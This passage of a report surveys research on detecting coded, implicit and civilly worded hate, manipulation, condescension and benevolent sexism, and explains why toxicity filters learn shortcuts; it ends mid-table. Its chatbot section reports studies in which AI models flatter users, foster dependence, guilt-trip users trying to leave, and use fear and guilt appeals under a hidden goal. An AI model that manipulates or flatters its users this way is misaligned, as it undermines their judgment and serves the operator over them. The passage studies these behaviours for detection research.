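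| Twitter | 2.5 | 1.2 | 4.6 |

EarShot improved on the older methods, but its scores were very low outside the Reddit collection. On Twitter, the best direct version found 60% of the hidden terms, but less than 1% of its suggestions were correct, so a moderator would have had to read more than 100 suggestions for each real dog whistle. The best keyword version was right 10% of the time but found only 1.5% of the terms.

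On Gab, the keyword version mostly returned open slurs, while the much simpler Word2Vec found subtler terms. Sasse and colleagues attribute this partly to the hate-speech classifier, which kept only the most overt posts. A system that first selects posts for harsh language will discard many of the civil posts where dog whistles occur.

The scores are also an imperfect guide to real use. If EarShot found a genuine dog whistle that was missing from the glossary, FETCH! counted it as a mistake. The hidden terms were new to the system's list, but the language models may have seen the glossary during training, so the test may partly measure how well they rediscover known terms. Sasse and colleagues used fairly small open models, and larger ones might do better.

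The system still had more trouble finding recent terms. It tended to miss "jogger", which acquired a racist meaning in 2020 after the killing of Ahmaud Arbery, a black man, and to return older, better-known expressions. It also missed every emoji. A model has few coded uses of a new dog whistle to learn from, and ordinary uses of the same word may vastly outnumber them. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have learned some codes from articles that exposed them. If so, a model will learn a term only after the public does, when the people using the term have a reason to replace it.

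### Newer tests, on antisemitism and in Chinese

Antisemitism is a hard test for filters because it draws on old conspiracy theories that writers can invoke without naming Jews. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets, 17% of which human annotators had labelled antisemitic. The annotators used the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition, which many governments have adopted but critics consider a threat to free speech about Israel.

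Llama 3.1 70B did best, with an F1 score of 0.66. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so a model with this score might catch two thirds of the antisemitic tweets and be wrong in a third of its flags. The most helpful instructions were to check for sarcasm and criticism, to ask whether the author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it, and to judge the author's attitude to Jews. Explicitly instructing the models to compare the tweet with the definition did not help most of them. Part of the gap between models and annotators may come from missing context, as the annotators could look at images, links and replies.

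Patel and colleagues also examined 260 tweets that all eight models got wrong. Most of the false alarms involved offensive language, tone or stereotypes, while most of the misses involved quotations and news-style reports. Although these models can in principle follow a written policy, they flagged a misspelling of "likes" and a baseball player's name because both resembled a slur.

Definitions proved more useful in Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, which deals with reports of incidents rather than hateful posts themselves. GPT-4o labelled the type of antisemitism in 4,410 reports from American campuses. Adding short definitions of each type raised its F1 score for historical antisemitic tropes from 0.62 to 0.75. Definitions did not generally help with physical acts such as assault or the destruction of property,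 where worked examples were more useful. The improvement on tropes fits the GPT-3 results, where a definition also helped the model use what it had learned about coded language.

GPT-4o looked much more accurate on invented reports than on real news. It raised no false alarms on invented reports of harmless Jewish events, such as folk dance classes. On 224 real articles from student newspapers, only 27% of its flags were correct, and it found 10 of the 19 articles that described antisemitic incidents. These figures are rough because there were so few incidents. The real articles also included coverage of Israel and Gaza, which is much harder to tell apart from antisemitism than reports of harmless events are.

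Most of this research is on American English, and coded terms rarely keep their hidden meaning in translation. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on coded language in Chinese online reviews, where the code hides an opinion of a product or service rather than hatred of a group. The models, which included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, received a definition and several examples. DeepSeek had the best balance of precision and recall. Gemini caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision. An operator would still have to choose between missing coded reviews and flagging ordinary ones.

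## Hate that is implied and not stated

A glossary of coded terms cannot help a filter when every word in a sentence has its ordinary meaning. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2020) discusses the remark "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". It contains no insulting words and, taken literally, only gives advice about hiring, but most listeners will conclude that the speaker thinks women are less qualified. Researchers call the more hostile examples implicit hate, meaning language that disparages a protected group indirectly, without slurs or open insults.

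### How listeners reach the unstated claim

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the name implicature to what a speaker conveys without saying it. He argued that listeners expect speakers to cooperate with them by being truthful, relevant, clear and suitably informative. If a remark seems to serve no purpose when taken literally, listeners look for an unstated thought that would give it one. For the remark about hiring, the reasoning has four steps:

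1. The speaker advises against lowering standards as a way to hire more women.
2. This advice has a point only if lower standards would lead to more women getting jobs.
3. Lower standards would have that effect if fewer women than men met the current ones. Listeners who know the stereotype that women are less able will think of this explanation at once.
4. The speaker could expect listeners to think of it and did nothing to stop them, so they take it as part of the message.

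Listeners only have to know the stereotype to draw the inference, even if they don't believe it. Khoo explains code words such as "inner city" in a similar way, but here no single phrase prompts the inference.

The speaker can easily cancel the conclusion, for example by adding that plenty of excellent women have applied. The setting can also weaken it. If a manager has just proposed dropping a degree requirement to attract women, the remark may simply be a reply to that proposal.

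### Collections of implied hate

Older research collections contained few examples of implied hate for training filters. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) compared the share of hateful posts that contained swear words in earlier collections. The share was 70% and 74% in two large Twitter collections.

Social Bias Frames came with a collection of 44,671 posts from several sources. Annotators named the group that a biased post targeted and wrote out the implied claim, so researchers can test both whether a model flags a post and whether it understands it. The collection is less useful for testing models on civilly worded hate. According to ElSherief and colleagues, 28.5% of its hateful posts contain swear words, and 31% of its posts are questions that set up a cruel joke. A classifier could learn to recognise the joke format without understanding the stereotype.

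ElSherief and colleagues started their own collection, also called Latent Hatred, from the Southern Poverty Law Center's list of American hate groups. They downloaded 4.7 million tweets from 2015 to 2017, taken from the three most-followed Twitter accounts in each of eight ideologies, then searched for words typical of each ideology. To remove open hate, they discarded tweets that an older classifier, HateSonar, rated offensive and any that contained a word from either of two lists of swear words and slurs.

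Three crowd workers labelled each remaining tweet, and a majority vote classified 933 as explicit hate, 4,909 as implicit hate and 13,291 as not hateful. Explicit hate is rare here because the researchers had filtered most of it out, so these numbers do not measure how common implicit hate is on Twitter.

Three trained research assistants then sorted the implicit tweets into six categories and rejected about 15% of them as not hateful. The table gives each category's share of the remaining 4,153 tweets and the share that the best classifier missed in testing.

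| Category | What it covers | Share of tweets | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Claims that white people are the real victims of racism | 35% | 30% |
| Incitement | Praise for hate groups, their ideas or their power | 28% | 36% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Links between a group and crime, terrorism or other bad traits | 25% | 23% |
| Inferiority | Suggestions that one group is worth less than another | 6% | 12% |
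| Irony | Sarcasm, humour or satire that demeans a group | 3% | 9% |
| Threats and intimidation | Veiled threats and calls to take away rights | 1% | 6% |

The low miss rates in the last three rows may be misleading. Because these categories were rare, ElSherief and colleagues enlarged them before the test with tweets that an early classifier had picked out and posts from two other collections. They warn that the added tweets may be easier to classify and that the posts from other collections may contain superficial clues. The categories also include some hate stated openly in civil words, such as a demand to end all non-white immigration, and recognizing it requires no inference.

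The best classifier was a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, trained on part of the collection. It reached an F1 score of 0.70, with 68% precision and 73% recall. Classifiers that relied on individual words and short phrases reached up to 0.64, so vocabulary helps a lot in detecting implied hate even without slurs, probably because hate groups keep returning to the same topics.

Perspective API, which was not trained on these tweets, scored 0.55, and half of the tweets it flagged were not hateful. The published figures imply that about 36% of the test tweets were hateful, so a filter that let everything through would have been right about 64% of the time, as often as Perspective.

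ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 hateful tweets that their classifier had missed. In 19 of them, the meaning depended on how parts of the text related to each other. In "I like him and he's white", for example, the word "and" suggests that being white is a reason to like him. Another 25 depended on how the writer presented a person or group, as in a headline about three convicted Muslims. Giving the classifier facts about the people and groups in a tweet did not improve its score.

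Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues used GPT-3 to write the examples in *ToxiGen* (2022), a collection of more than 274,000 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them toxic and the rest harmless. *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (2023) describes how the ToxiGen team gave GPT-3 sample statements and used a toxicity classifier to steer its writing. This let them produce many subtle statements and cover groups that earlier collections had neglected.

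People mistook 90.5% of a sample of ToxiGen's machine-written statements for human writing. Further training on ToxiGen improved existing classifiers on three collections of human-written posts, which suggests that the statements resemble real hate in useful ways. But the statements have no speaker, audience or preceding conversation, so their labels can only record what readers think a sentence implies, not what anyone meant by it.

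Results on one hate-speech collection may not carry over to another. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews studies that trained a model on one collection and tested it on a different one. In several of them, F1 scores fell by about 0.3.

### Teaching models six kinds of disguise

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Code*, object that the Latent Hatred categories follow no single principle. Irony is a way of speaking, for instance, while inferiority is a claim about a group. They propose six "codetypes", which describe only how a writer disguises the message:

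- **Abbreviation:** initials or a short form replace a phrase.
- **Metaphor:** the writer compares a group to something else, often an animal.
- **Irony:** the intended meaning conflicts with the literal one, as when praise serves as an insult.
- **Pun:** a harmless word replaces an offensive one that sounds similar.
- **Idiom:** the writer uses an informal or regional expression.
- **Argot:** the expression makes sense only to people who know a particular community.

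Wei and colleagues listed candidates from work on Chinese rhetoric and internet slang, then narrowed the list to six, which accounted for about 80% of a sample of 200 Chinese posts. Most of the six involve disguised words, so a reader who knows the expression may not need to infer anything else. The remark about hiring standards fits none of the six.

They tested the codetypes on one Chinese and two English collections, using three open language models. In one set-up, they described the codetypes in the instructions and asked the model whether a post was hateful. In the other, they gave the model the post and the descriptions, and a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) classified the post. The table shows the best F1 scores with the probe.

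| Collection | Language | Without codetypes | With codetypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiCN | Chinese | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Latent Hatred | English | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| ISHate | English | 0.66 | 0.73 |

These gains are probably overstated. Each score with codetypes is the best of 63 combinations of model, method and description, while each score without them is the best of three. Some combinations did much worse than using no codetypes, and one model's score on ISHate fell from 0.55 to 0.14. The best score on Latent Hatred was also no higher than the one ElSherief and colleagues had obtained with BERT, a much smaller model, although the two studies split the data differently.

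Asking the models directly worked poorly. On the Chinese posts, the best score came without codetypes, and on the English collections no score exceeded 0.43. Longer descriptions could also cause false positives. The models flagged more neutral statements about sensitive groups, and one treated a Chinese abbreviation meaning "LOL" as a sign of hate.

### When naming a group is enough

A model used to detect implied hate can flag posts that contain none. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested LLaMA-2-7b, Mixtral-8x7b and GPT-3.5-Turbo on Latent Hatred, the Social Bias Frames posts and ToxiGen. They compared recall with precision. Recall is higher than precision when a model flags more posts than are actually hateful. For example, if 100 posts are hateful and a model flags 150, 75 of them correctly, recall is 75% (75 of 100) and precision is 50% (75 of 150).

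Mixtral flagged too many harmless posts in Latent Hatred. Its recall exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 percentage points, depending on how Zhang and colleagues phrased the question. LLaMA-2 also flagged too many harmless posts, in both Latent Hatred and Social Bias Frames. GPT-3.5 was more balanced and leaned slightly towards missing hate. One harmless tweet that could confuse the models reported that vandals had targeted a black woman's home in Maryland.

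The models did not show this general tendency on ToxiGen. Zhang and colleagues explain that its harmless statements either mention no sensitive group or mention one without a sensitive topic, as in a sentence about Muslim migration in the 19th century. A model can therefore do well on ToxiGen and still flag news reports about racist crimes. But this explanation is based on comparing the collections and reading examples, not on an experiment that changed only the group or the topic.

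The models' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct, so an operator could not rely on it to choose which cases to send to human moderators. On Latent Hatred, the best measure of confidence ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, propose a more direct check. Their system, FairToT, inserts different groups into the same sentence and asks a language model how likely each version is to be implicit hate. In their illustration, the scores are 0.88 for black people, 0.69 for white people and 0.82 for immigrants. FairToT calculates the variance of these scores and combines it with a measure of how much the model's treatment of each group varies between sentences:

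risk = 0.5 × (variance for the sentence ÷ 0.25) + 0.5 × (average variance for the groups)

If the risk reaches 0.35, FairToT prompts the model to judge the sentence again without regard to the group. The variance in the illustration is only about 0.006, which adds about 0.01 to the risk. By this formula, even a 19-point gap between groups would rarely lead to a correction.

Ren and colleagues report that FairToT reduces the differences in scores between groups. But FairToT instructs the model to keep the scores within 0.02 of each other, so similar scores mainly show that the model followed instructions. Equal scores may not be correct for implied hate, because the implication depends on the stereotype. For example, most listeners would not take "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more men" to imply that men are less able.

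### Consulting a simulated community

Other researchers have recently tried to give detection systems the background knowledge that listeners use. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) describes a system built around Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One copy of the model acts as a moderator. If its judgment of a post is uncertain, the system brings in another copy, which plays a member of the targeted group and has information from Wikipedia about that group's history. For a post whose writer wants America to return to how the South used to be, that information could include slavery and the segregation laws.

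They tested the system on 100 ToxiGen statements about each of six groups and compared it with simpler ways of prompting the same model.

| Method | Hateful statements caught | Harmless statements passed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 42.2% | 97.7% |
| Question with worked examples | 51.3% | 96.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 59.3% | 95.5% |
| Moderator with simulated community | 75.0% | 96.9% |

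For statements about Muslims, the share of hate caught rose from 56% with step-by-step reasoning to 79% with the full system. For statements about black people, it fell slightly, from 82% to 80%. The moderator alone caught about 35% on average, and none of the hateful statements about LGBTQ people. The same model did better when prompted directly, so comparing the full system with the moderator alone exaggerates the benefit of consultation.

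Gemini mostly erred by missing hate, unlike the models that Zhang and colleagues tested on tweets. But its low number of false alarms is weak evidence of how it would perform on real posts, because ToxiGen's harmless statements are easy to recognise. Gajewska and colleagues also gave the system the name of the targeted group, which a platform would have to work out for itself.

The simulated group members came from a language model and an encyclopedia, with no input from real members. The system still missed some statements that relied on social knowledge. In one, the speaker asked women why they were fighting for the vote when they already had it, which dismisses their other demands without mentioning them.

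### How far people agree

Researchers judge all these systems against human labels, but people often disagree about what a post implies. In the first round of labelling for Latent Hatred, all three workers agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets, and two of the three agreed on another 49.7%. A typical worker therefore matched the majority on about 83% of the tweets that had one, even with their own vote included. BERT matched the final labels 78% of the time. The comparison is rough because the workers chose between three labels and BERT between two, but it suggests that a classifier cannot improve much more before it starts fitting the opinions of particular annotators.

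Annotators find finer distinctions even harder. Crowd workers agreed less than 30% of the time on the six Latent Hatred categories, so ElSherief and colleagues trained assistants for the task. The assistants reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The annotators who sorted Chinese posts for Wei and colleagues reached 0.43.

Some disagreement depends on the reader. *Misreading uncivil and intolerant antiimmigration content in digital spheres* reports a European survey in which participants rated rude anti-immigration posts as more intolerant than openly intolerant ones. Participants who had recently posted online hate were worse at recognising both kinds of post and saw less difference between them.

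Kümpel and Unkel's *Differential perceptions of and reactions to incivil and intolerant user comments* had a more encouraging result. German internet users considered intolerant comments offensive and harmful, but not comments that were merely uncivil. The two studies used different material, which may explain why their results conflict.

An experiment by Rossini and colleagues could separate the effects of tone and content. They planned to show realistic social media posts to 2,000 people each in Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The posts are all intolerant, but they vary in tone (civil or uncivil), target (women or LGBT people) and type (discrimination, hate or violent threats). Participants would rate how harmful a post is and say whether they would report or block it and whether they support moderation.

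Rossini and colleagues expect people to judge intolerant posts more harshly when the tone is uncivil, a bias that filters trained on human ratings could copy. They also expect these posts to affect members of the targeted groups more strongly, whatever the tone. If so, the choice of annotators would matter. They have published only the study design and these predictions, in a January 2025 conference paper.

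Even when a post's meaning is obvious, people disagree about what the platform should do. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post that called its targets animals and demanded their punishment. Most wanted the platform to act, but support was lower in the United States than in countries such as France, Brazil and South Africa. In every country, people who valued protection from harm over free speech were more likely to want the post removed or the account suspended.

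## Manipulation carried out politely

The remark about hiring standards hides an insult in a civil sentence, but a speaker can also do harm without insulting anyone. Manipulators use praise, concern and guilt to steer people towards choices that serve the manipulator, and these methods work because they sound kind. Manipulation harms the person being spoken to, whereas a polite request to a chatbot for dangerous help endangers other people.

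Suppose a firm in another city offers Anna a job. Her partner, Ben, says, "I'm so proud of you. I just want you to be happy." When she says she will probably accept, he replies, "I only worry because you were so lonely last time you lived away." She says she would cope. "Then you should go," he says. "Don't think about me, I'll manage somehow." Anna turns the job down, and Ben tells her, "You always make the right decision in the end."

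A caring partner could have written any one of these messages. Together they look manipulative because Ben makes Anna doubt herself or feel guilty whenever she moves towards leaving, then praises her for giving in. Their relationship matters too, because she trusts his account of how she felt last time. Ben also gains from her decision, and his worry would look more honest if he had offered to move with her. A filter that reads one message at a time has none of this information, and even the full conversation doesn't show whether Anna really was lonely.

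### Scams that begin as friendships

In some romance scams, the scammer chats with the victim for weeks before mentioning money. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to write 250 week-long dialogues of this friendly stage for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Experts on such scams checked 40% of the dialogues. The researchers then ran three filters on every message. The table shows the share of conversations in which a filter flagged at least one message.

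| Conversations | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's moderation tool | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance scams, friendly stage | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

In the romance scams, the filters flagged only harmless messages. OpenAI's tool, for example, classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Gressel and colleagues therefore count no true detections and suggest that filters should follow whole conversations.

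OpenAI's tool and Perspective, which mainly screen for toxic or harmful speech, unsurprisingly missed every kind of scam. Llama Guard's result is more informative because it caught nearly all the tax scams, which use urgent and threatening language. The romance dialogues ended before the scammer asked for money, and Llama Guard might have caught that request. By the time a scammer asks for money, however, the victim already trusts them.

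### Where persuasion ends

Manipulation has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes three main approaches, each with awkward exceptions.

| Manipulation as | Example that fits | Example that does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence that bypasses conscious reasoning | Misdirection | Guilt trips and nagging, which people usually notice |
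| Trickery that causes a faulty belief, desire or feeling | Making someone feel excessive guilt | Peer pressure without any deception |
| Pressure that falls short of coercion | Sulking until someone gives in | Deception without any pressure |

On the first view, Ben manipulates Anna only if she doesn't notice what he is doing. On the second, it depends on whether her guilt and self-doubt are out of proportion to the facts. On the third, he manipulates her by making it emotionally painful to leave. Some philosophers combine trickery and pressure in one definition, while others, such as Shlomo Cohen, argue that manipulation has no sharp boundary.

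*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately undermines a person's ability to reason. Rational persuasion instead relies on evidence, sound reasons and open goals. The study distinguishes the harm in the process, which occurs even if the attempt fails, from any harmful outcome. By this standard, Ben could have wronged Anna even if she had taken the job. The European Union's AI Act is narrower and prohibits manipulative AI practices only if they cause significant harm or are likely to.

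### Manipulative dialogue from films

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines mental manipulation as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception "for the manipulator's benefit". Taken literally, this definition includes an honest job applicant who impresses an employer and excludes someone who manipulates a friend for the friend's own good.

Their collection has 4,000 conversations between pairs of film characters. To find candidate dialogues, they searched scripts for 175 phrases common in manipulation and trained a classifier on examples they had checked by hand. Three students judged each dialogue, and their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.596).

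All three students agreed on 2,915 dialogues, about 69% of which were manipulative. On a test portion of these, GPT-4 Turbo was right 65.7% of the time, worse than a filter that flagged every dialogue would have done. Its accuracy rose to 72.4% with three worked examples. Llama-2-13B, a smaller open model, reached 76.8% after training on part of the collection.

GPT-4 Turbo also flagged 312 of the 899 harmless dialogues as manipulative. Wang and colleagues noticed that it tended to mistake profanity for manipulation. Tone was a poor guide, since joy and anger were the most common emotions in both manipulative and harmless dialogues, according to an emotion classifier.

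They also tested whether training on toxic language would help models detect manipulation. RoBERTa, a small language model, reached 67.4% accuracy after training on ToxiGen's statements about minorities and 76.6% after training on manipulative dialogue. Llama-2-13B stayed at 69.6% after training on ToxiGen, but it flagged nearly every dialogue both before and after, so its accuracy is weak evidence of whether the training data helped.

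MentalManip is an imperfect test of polite manipulation because the 11 techniques it labels include intimidation and displays of anger. GPT-4 Turbo identified 86% of cases of intimidation but only 40% of those labelled "persuasion or seduction", a category that does not clearly separate persuasion from manipulation. It found 82% of cases of feigned innocence, but about four in five of the dialogues it gave this label were false positives.

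Film dialogue is also more dramatic than most conversation. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) uses reality shows in which several people interact, and *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) uses 5,000 dialogues from web videos. Both sources are closer to everyday speech, though television producers also select for drama.

### Chatbots that flatter and cling

Chatbots can also manipulate their users. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 chatbot models for dark patterns, which are design features that steer users against their own intentions, often for profit. They wrote 660 prompts, some by hand and the rest with help from language models, and collected one reply to each prompt from each model. Three language models then judged the replies. The table gives each behaviour's average rate and the range of agreement between human annotators and the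 three judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa.

| Behaviour | What counts | Rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning while rephrasing it | 79% | 0.42–0.56 |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship | 77% | 0.62–0.72 |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content | 55% | 0.90–0.98 |
| Anthropomorphism | Presenting itself as a person | 35% | 0.64–0.75 |
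| Brand bias | Favouring its maker's products | 29% | 0.44–0.49 |
| Sycophancy | Bending the truth to support the user's beliefs | 13% | 0.27–0.73 |

The average across all six was 48%, but this figure combines different problems. A chatbot that writes something harmful on request is not manipulating the person who asked for it. The high rate for user retention is also hard to interpret, because the prompts came from imaginary users who wanted friendship and emotional support. A kind reply to a lonely person could count as a dark pattern, even if it wasn't deceptive. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and single replies cannot show how a relationship develops.

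A companion app's motive is easier to see when a user tries to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o chat with six of these apps and say goodbye a total of 1,200 times. In 37% of cases, the app used one of six tactics to prolong the conversation, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. "You're leaving already?" is harmless from a party host, but most of these apps earn more when people stay longer. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People kept talking out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

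Newer models also manipulate users in longer conversations. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios, including shopping decisions and requests for emotional support. GPT-4o played the user for four turns, then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite similar general ability, so more capable models are not always more manipulative.

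None of the models flatly denied facts, and sycophantic feedback was among their most common strategies. Emotional blackmail and attempts to make the user dependent appeared mainly in later turns, so a check of the opening messages would often miss them. These two strategies were the most strongly linked to the simulated user, GPT-4o, giving up its judgment (correlations with resistance of −0.81 and −0.73). The total scores are a rough guide to harm because "strategic sandbagging", another common strategy, was associated with more resistance, and real people may react differently from GPT-4o.

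Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India either talk to Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or health supplements, or read one-sided information cards. In replies about public policy, the model used at least one manipulative tactic 30.3% of the time when instructed to use them, and 8.8% of the time when given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, disparagement of others and appeals to guilt.

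The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on public policy, so counting manipulative replies is a poor way to measure influence. Flattery was not among the eight tactics that Akbulut and colleagues counted, so the model may have used more polite manipulation than they recorded.

### Condescension without bad intent

People who condescend to others often mean well and may gain nothing from it. In *Don't Patronize Me!*, Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2020) define language as condescending when it shows a superior attitude towards people or presents them as objects of pity. For example, an appeal may promise that one night in a sleeping bag will help to end homelessness, or praise poor people for being happy without possessions. Such language can make discrimination seem normal by presenting people as helpless and their problems as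 easy to solve.

Pérez-Almendros and colleagues collected 10,637 paragraphs from news stories published in 20 countries between 2010 and 2018. Each contains one of ten keywords, such as "homeless", "refugee" or "women". They do not count openly offensive text as condescending, so all 995 paragraphs labelled condescending are civil in tone. Agreement between the two main annotators was a kappa of only 0.41, or 0.61 without the paragraphs that either considered borderline. A third annotator settled the clearest disagreements.

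The best classifier, RoBERTa, had an F1 score of 0.71, with 73% precision and 69% recall. Random guessing had 25% precision on the same test, which implies that about a quarter of the test paragraphs were condescending, compared with 9% of the full collection. If RoBERTa's error rates were the same on the full collection, roughly half of the paragraphs it flagged would not be condescending.

RoBERTa seems to have learned the vocabulary of pity, much as other classifiers learn swear words. It wrongly flagged a political complaint about health funding that used phrases such as "shocking failures". It did well on paragraphs in which privileged people offer help to others, where words like "us", "they" and "help" are common. But it scored only 0.21 on the idea that hardship makes people better, which had only 64 training examples, even though human annotators agreed most on this category.

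### Praise that confines people to a role

The psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske argued in 1996 that sexism can be affectionate as well as hostile. Their theory of ambivalent sexism pairs each hostile belief about women with a benevolent one. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) uses the following pairs to label speeches.

| Subject | Hostile sexism | Benevolent sexism |
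|---|---|---|
| Power | Women need male authority | Men should care for and protect women |
| Differences | Men are more competent in public life | Women are purer, more moral and more nurturing |
| Intimacy | Women use their sexuality to manipulate men | A man is incomplete without a woman |

Glick and Fiske's questionnaire includes the statement "Women should be cherished and protected by men." The speaker may sincerely consider this a compliment, but it implies that women are weak. A manager who believes that women are naturally caring may ask a female colleague to comfort upset staff and a male colleague to handle the budget. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that hostile and benevolent sexism are positively correlated, and that both help maintain men's power. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2007 study by Dardenne and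 colleagues in which benevolent sexism affected women's cognitive performance more than hostile sexism did.

The evidence on detecting benevolent sexism is mixed. *Divided by discipline?* (2024), a literature review, cites research suggesting that hostile sexism is easier for models to detect because it often depends on particular words. But *Automatic Detection of Sexist Statements Commonly Used at the Workplace* (2020) describes earlier models that had an F1 score of 0.80 for benevolent tweets and only 0.61 for hostile ones. These models may have learned stock phrases that recurred in the benevolent tweets. Researchers would need to check this by testing the models on harmless compliments with similar wording, such as praise for a particular nurse's kindness.

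## What toxicity classifiers and guard models learn from wording

A classifier that has memorised stock compliments can score well on tests for benevolent sexism without recognising sexism. Other filters can fail in the same way, because training only rewards a model for reproducing the labels on its examples. The weight a model gives to tone depends on what annotators had to decide and which texts the developers collected.

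### From a rater's answer to a blocked comment

Perspective API's definition of toxicity grew out of a concern with harassment. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between its developers and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video gaming. The developers concluded that abuse stops people from speaking. They cited a Pew Research Center survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. Perspective therefore estimates how a comment will affect a conversation.

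Tone affects toxicity labels from the first step, the question put to raters. Jigsaw's public definition says a toxic comment is both rude and likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to raters joined these conditions with "or", so rudeness alone was enough. In principle, raters could also mark a courteous comment as toxic if it was likely to drive people away. But they would have to imagine how its targets would react, while they could recognize rudeness from the wording.

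The raters' answers then become labels. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* describes comments that Jigsaw published for training such models, with ratings from almost 9,000 people. Usually 3 to 10 of them rated each comment. If 7 out of 10 call a comment toxic, a model trained on this data might predict a 70% chance that a reader will find it toxic. Training adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the raters' answers, and the model then applies what it learned to new text. Conversation AI, the Jigsaw research group behind Perspective, describes the toxicity score as a measure of how similar a text is to comments that people have called toxic or likely to make them leave a discussion.

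An archived copy of Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* describes the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. On that reading, a high score means that many readers would object to a comment, but it does not measure how much damage the comment does. Hartmann and colleagues doubt this reading because the scores do not reliably match the share of annotators who agree that a text is toxic.

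The last step is to compare the comment's score with a threshold. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes how Talk, a comment system for news sites, uses Perspective with a default threshold of 0.8. A writer whose comment scores higher gets a warning and a chance to revise it. If the new version scores below the threshold, it appears as normal. Otherwise, a moderator decides. A writer can therefore publish the same claim without a moderator's review by rewording it until the score is low enough.

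Suppose, with invented numbers, that 9 out of 10 raters call "This budget is a load of crap" toxic, and 3 out of 10 call "People on welfare should not be allowed to vote" toxic. A model that learns these shares perfectly will score the comments 0.9 and 0.3. Talk would warn the first writer and publish the second comment immediately, even though every part of the system had worked as intended. A high threshold makes this outcome more likely because civil hate tends to divide raters, as it did in the Latent Hatred collection, and so gets mid-range scores.

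Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 80 words, and that its documentation did not say so. A scholarly essay that opens with neutral background and reaches its hateful conclusion in the third paragraph would be scored only on its background.

### How a filter can learn the wrong thing and pass its test

Perspective is sensitive to tone partly because Jigsaw designed it to be. But if developers want a model to detect hate and it learns to detect harsh wording instead, that is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer in its training data but does not determine it.

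Invented numbers show why a model would do this. Suppose that developers train a classifier on 1,000 comments:

| | Harsh | Civil |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 450 | 50 |
| Harmless | 25 | 475 |

A classifier can easily learn to call every harsh comment hateful and every civil comment harmless, and this tone rule is right on 925 of the 1,000 comments. To do better, the classifier has to learn what makes a claim hateful from the other 75, which may involve a dozen groups and many different stereotypes. If the annotators mislabeled 5% of the comments, about 50 wrong labels are mixed in with those 75 informative exceptions. The problem is worse if the annotators themselves judge by tone, because they would label the 50 civil hateful comments harmless and the 25 harsh harmless ones hateful, and the tone rule would then match every label.

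Real classifiers learn a mixture of cues. Suppose this one ends up catching 95% of harshly worded hate and 20% of civilly worded hate, which are again invented figures. If c is the civil share of the hateful texts in a test set, then:

recall = 95% × (1 − c) + 20% × c

The table applies this formula to four test sets. The shares in the middle rows come from the intolerant content in Herrmann and colleagues' memes and Rossini's Brazilian comments.

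| Civil share of the hateful texts | Recall |
|---|---|
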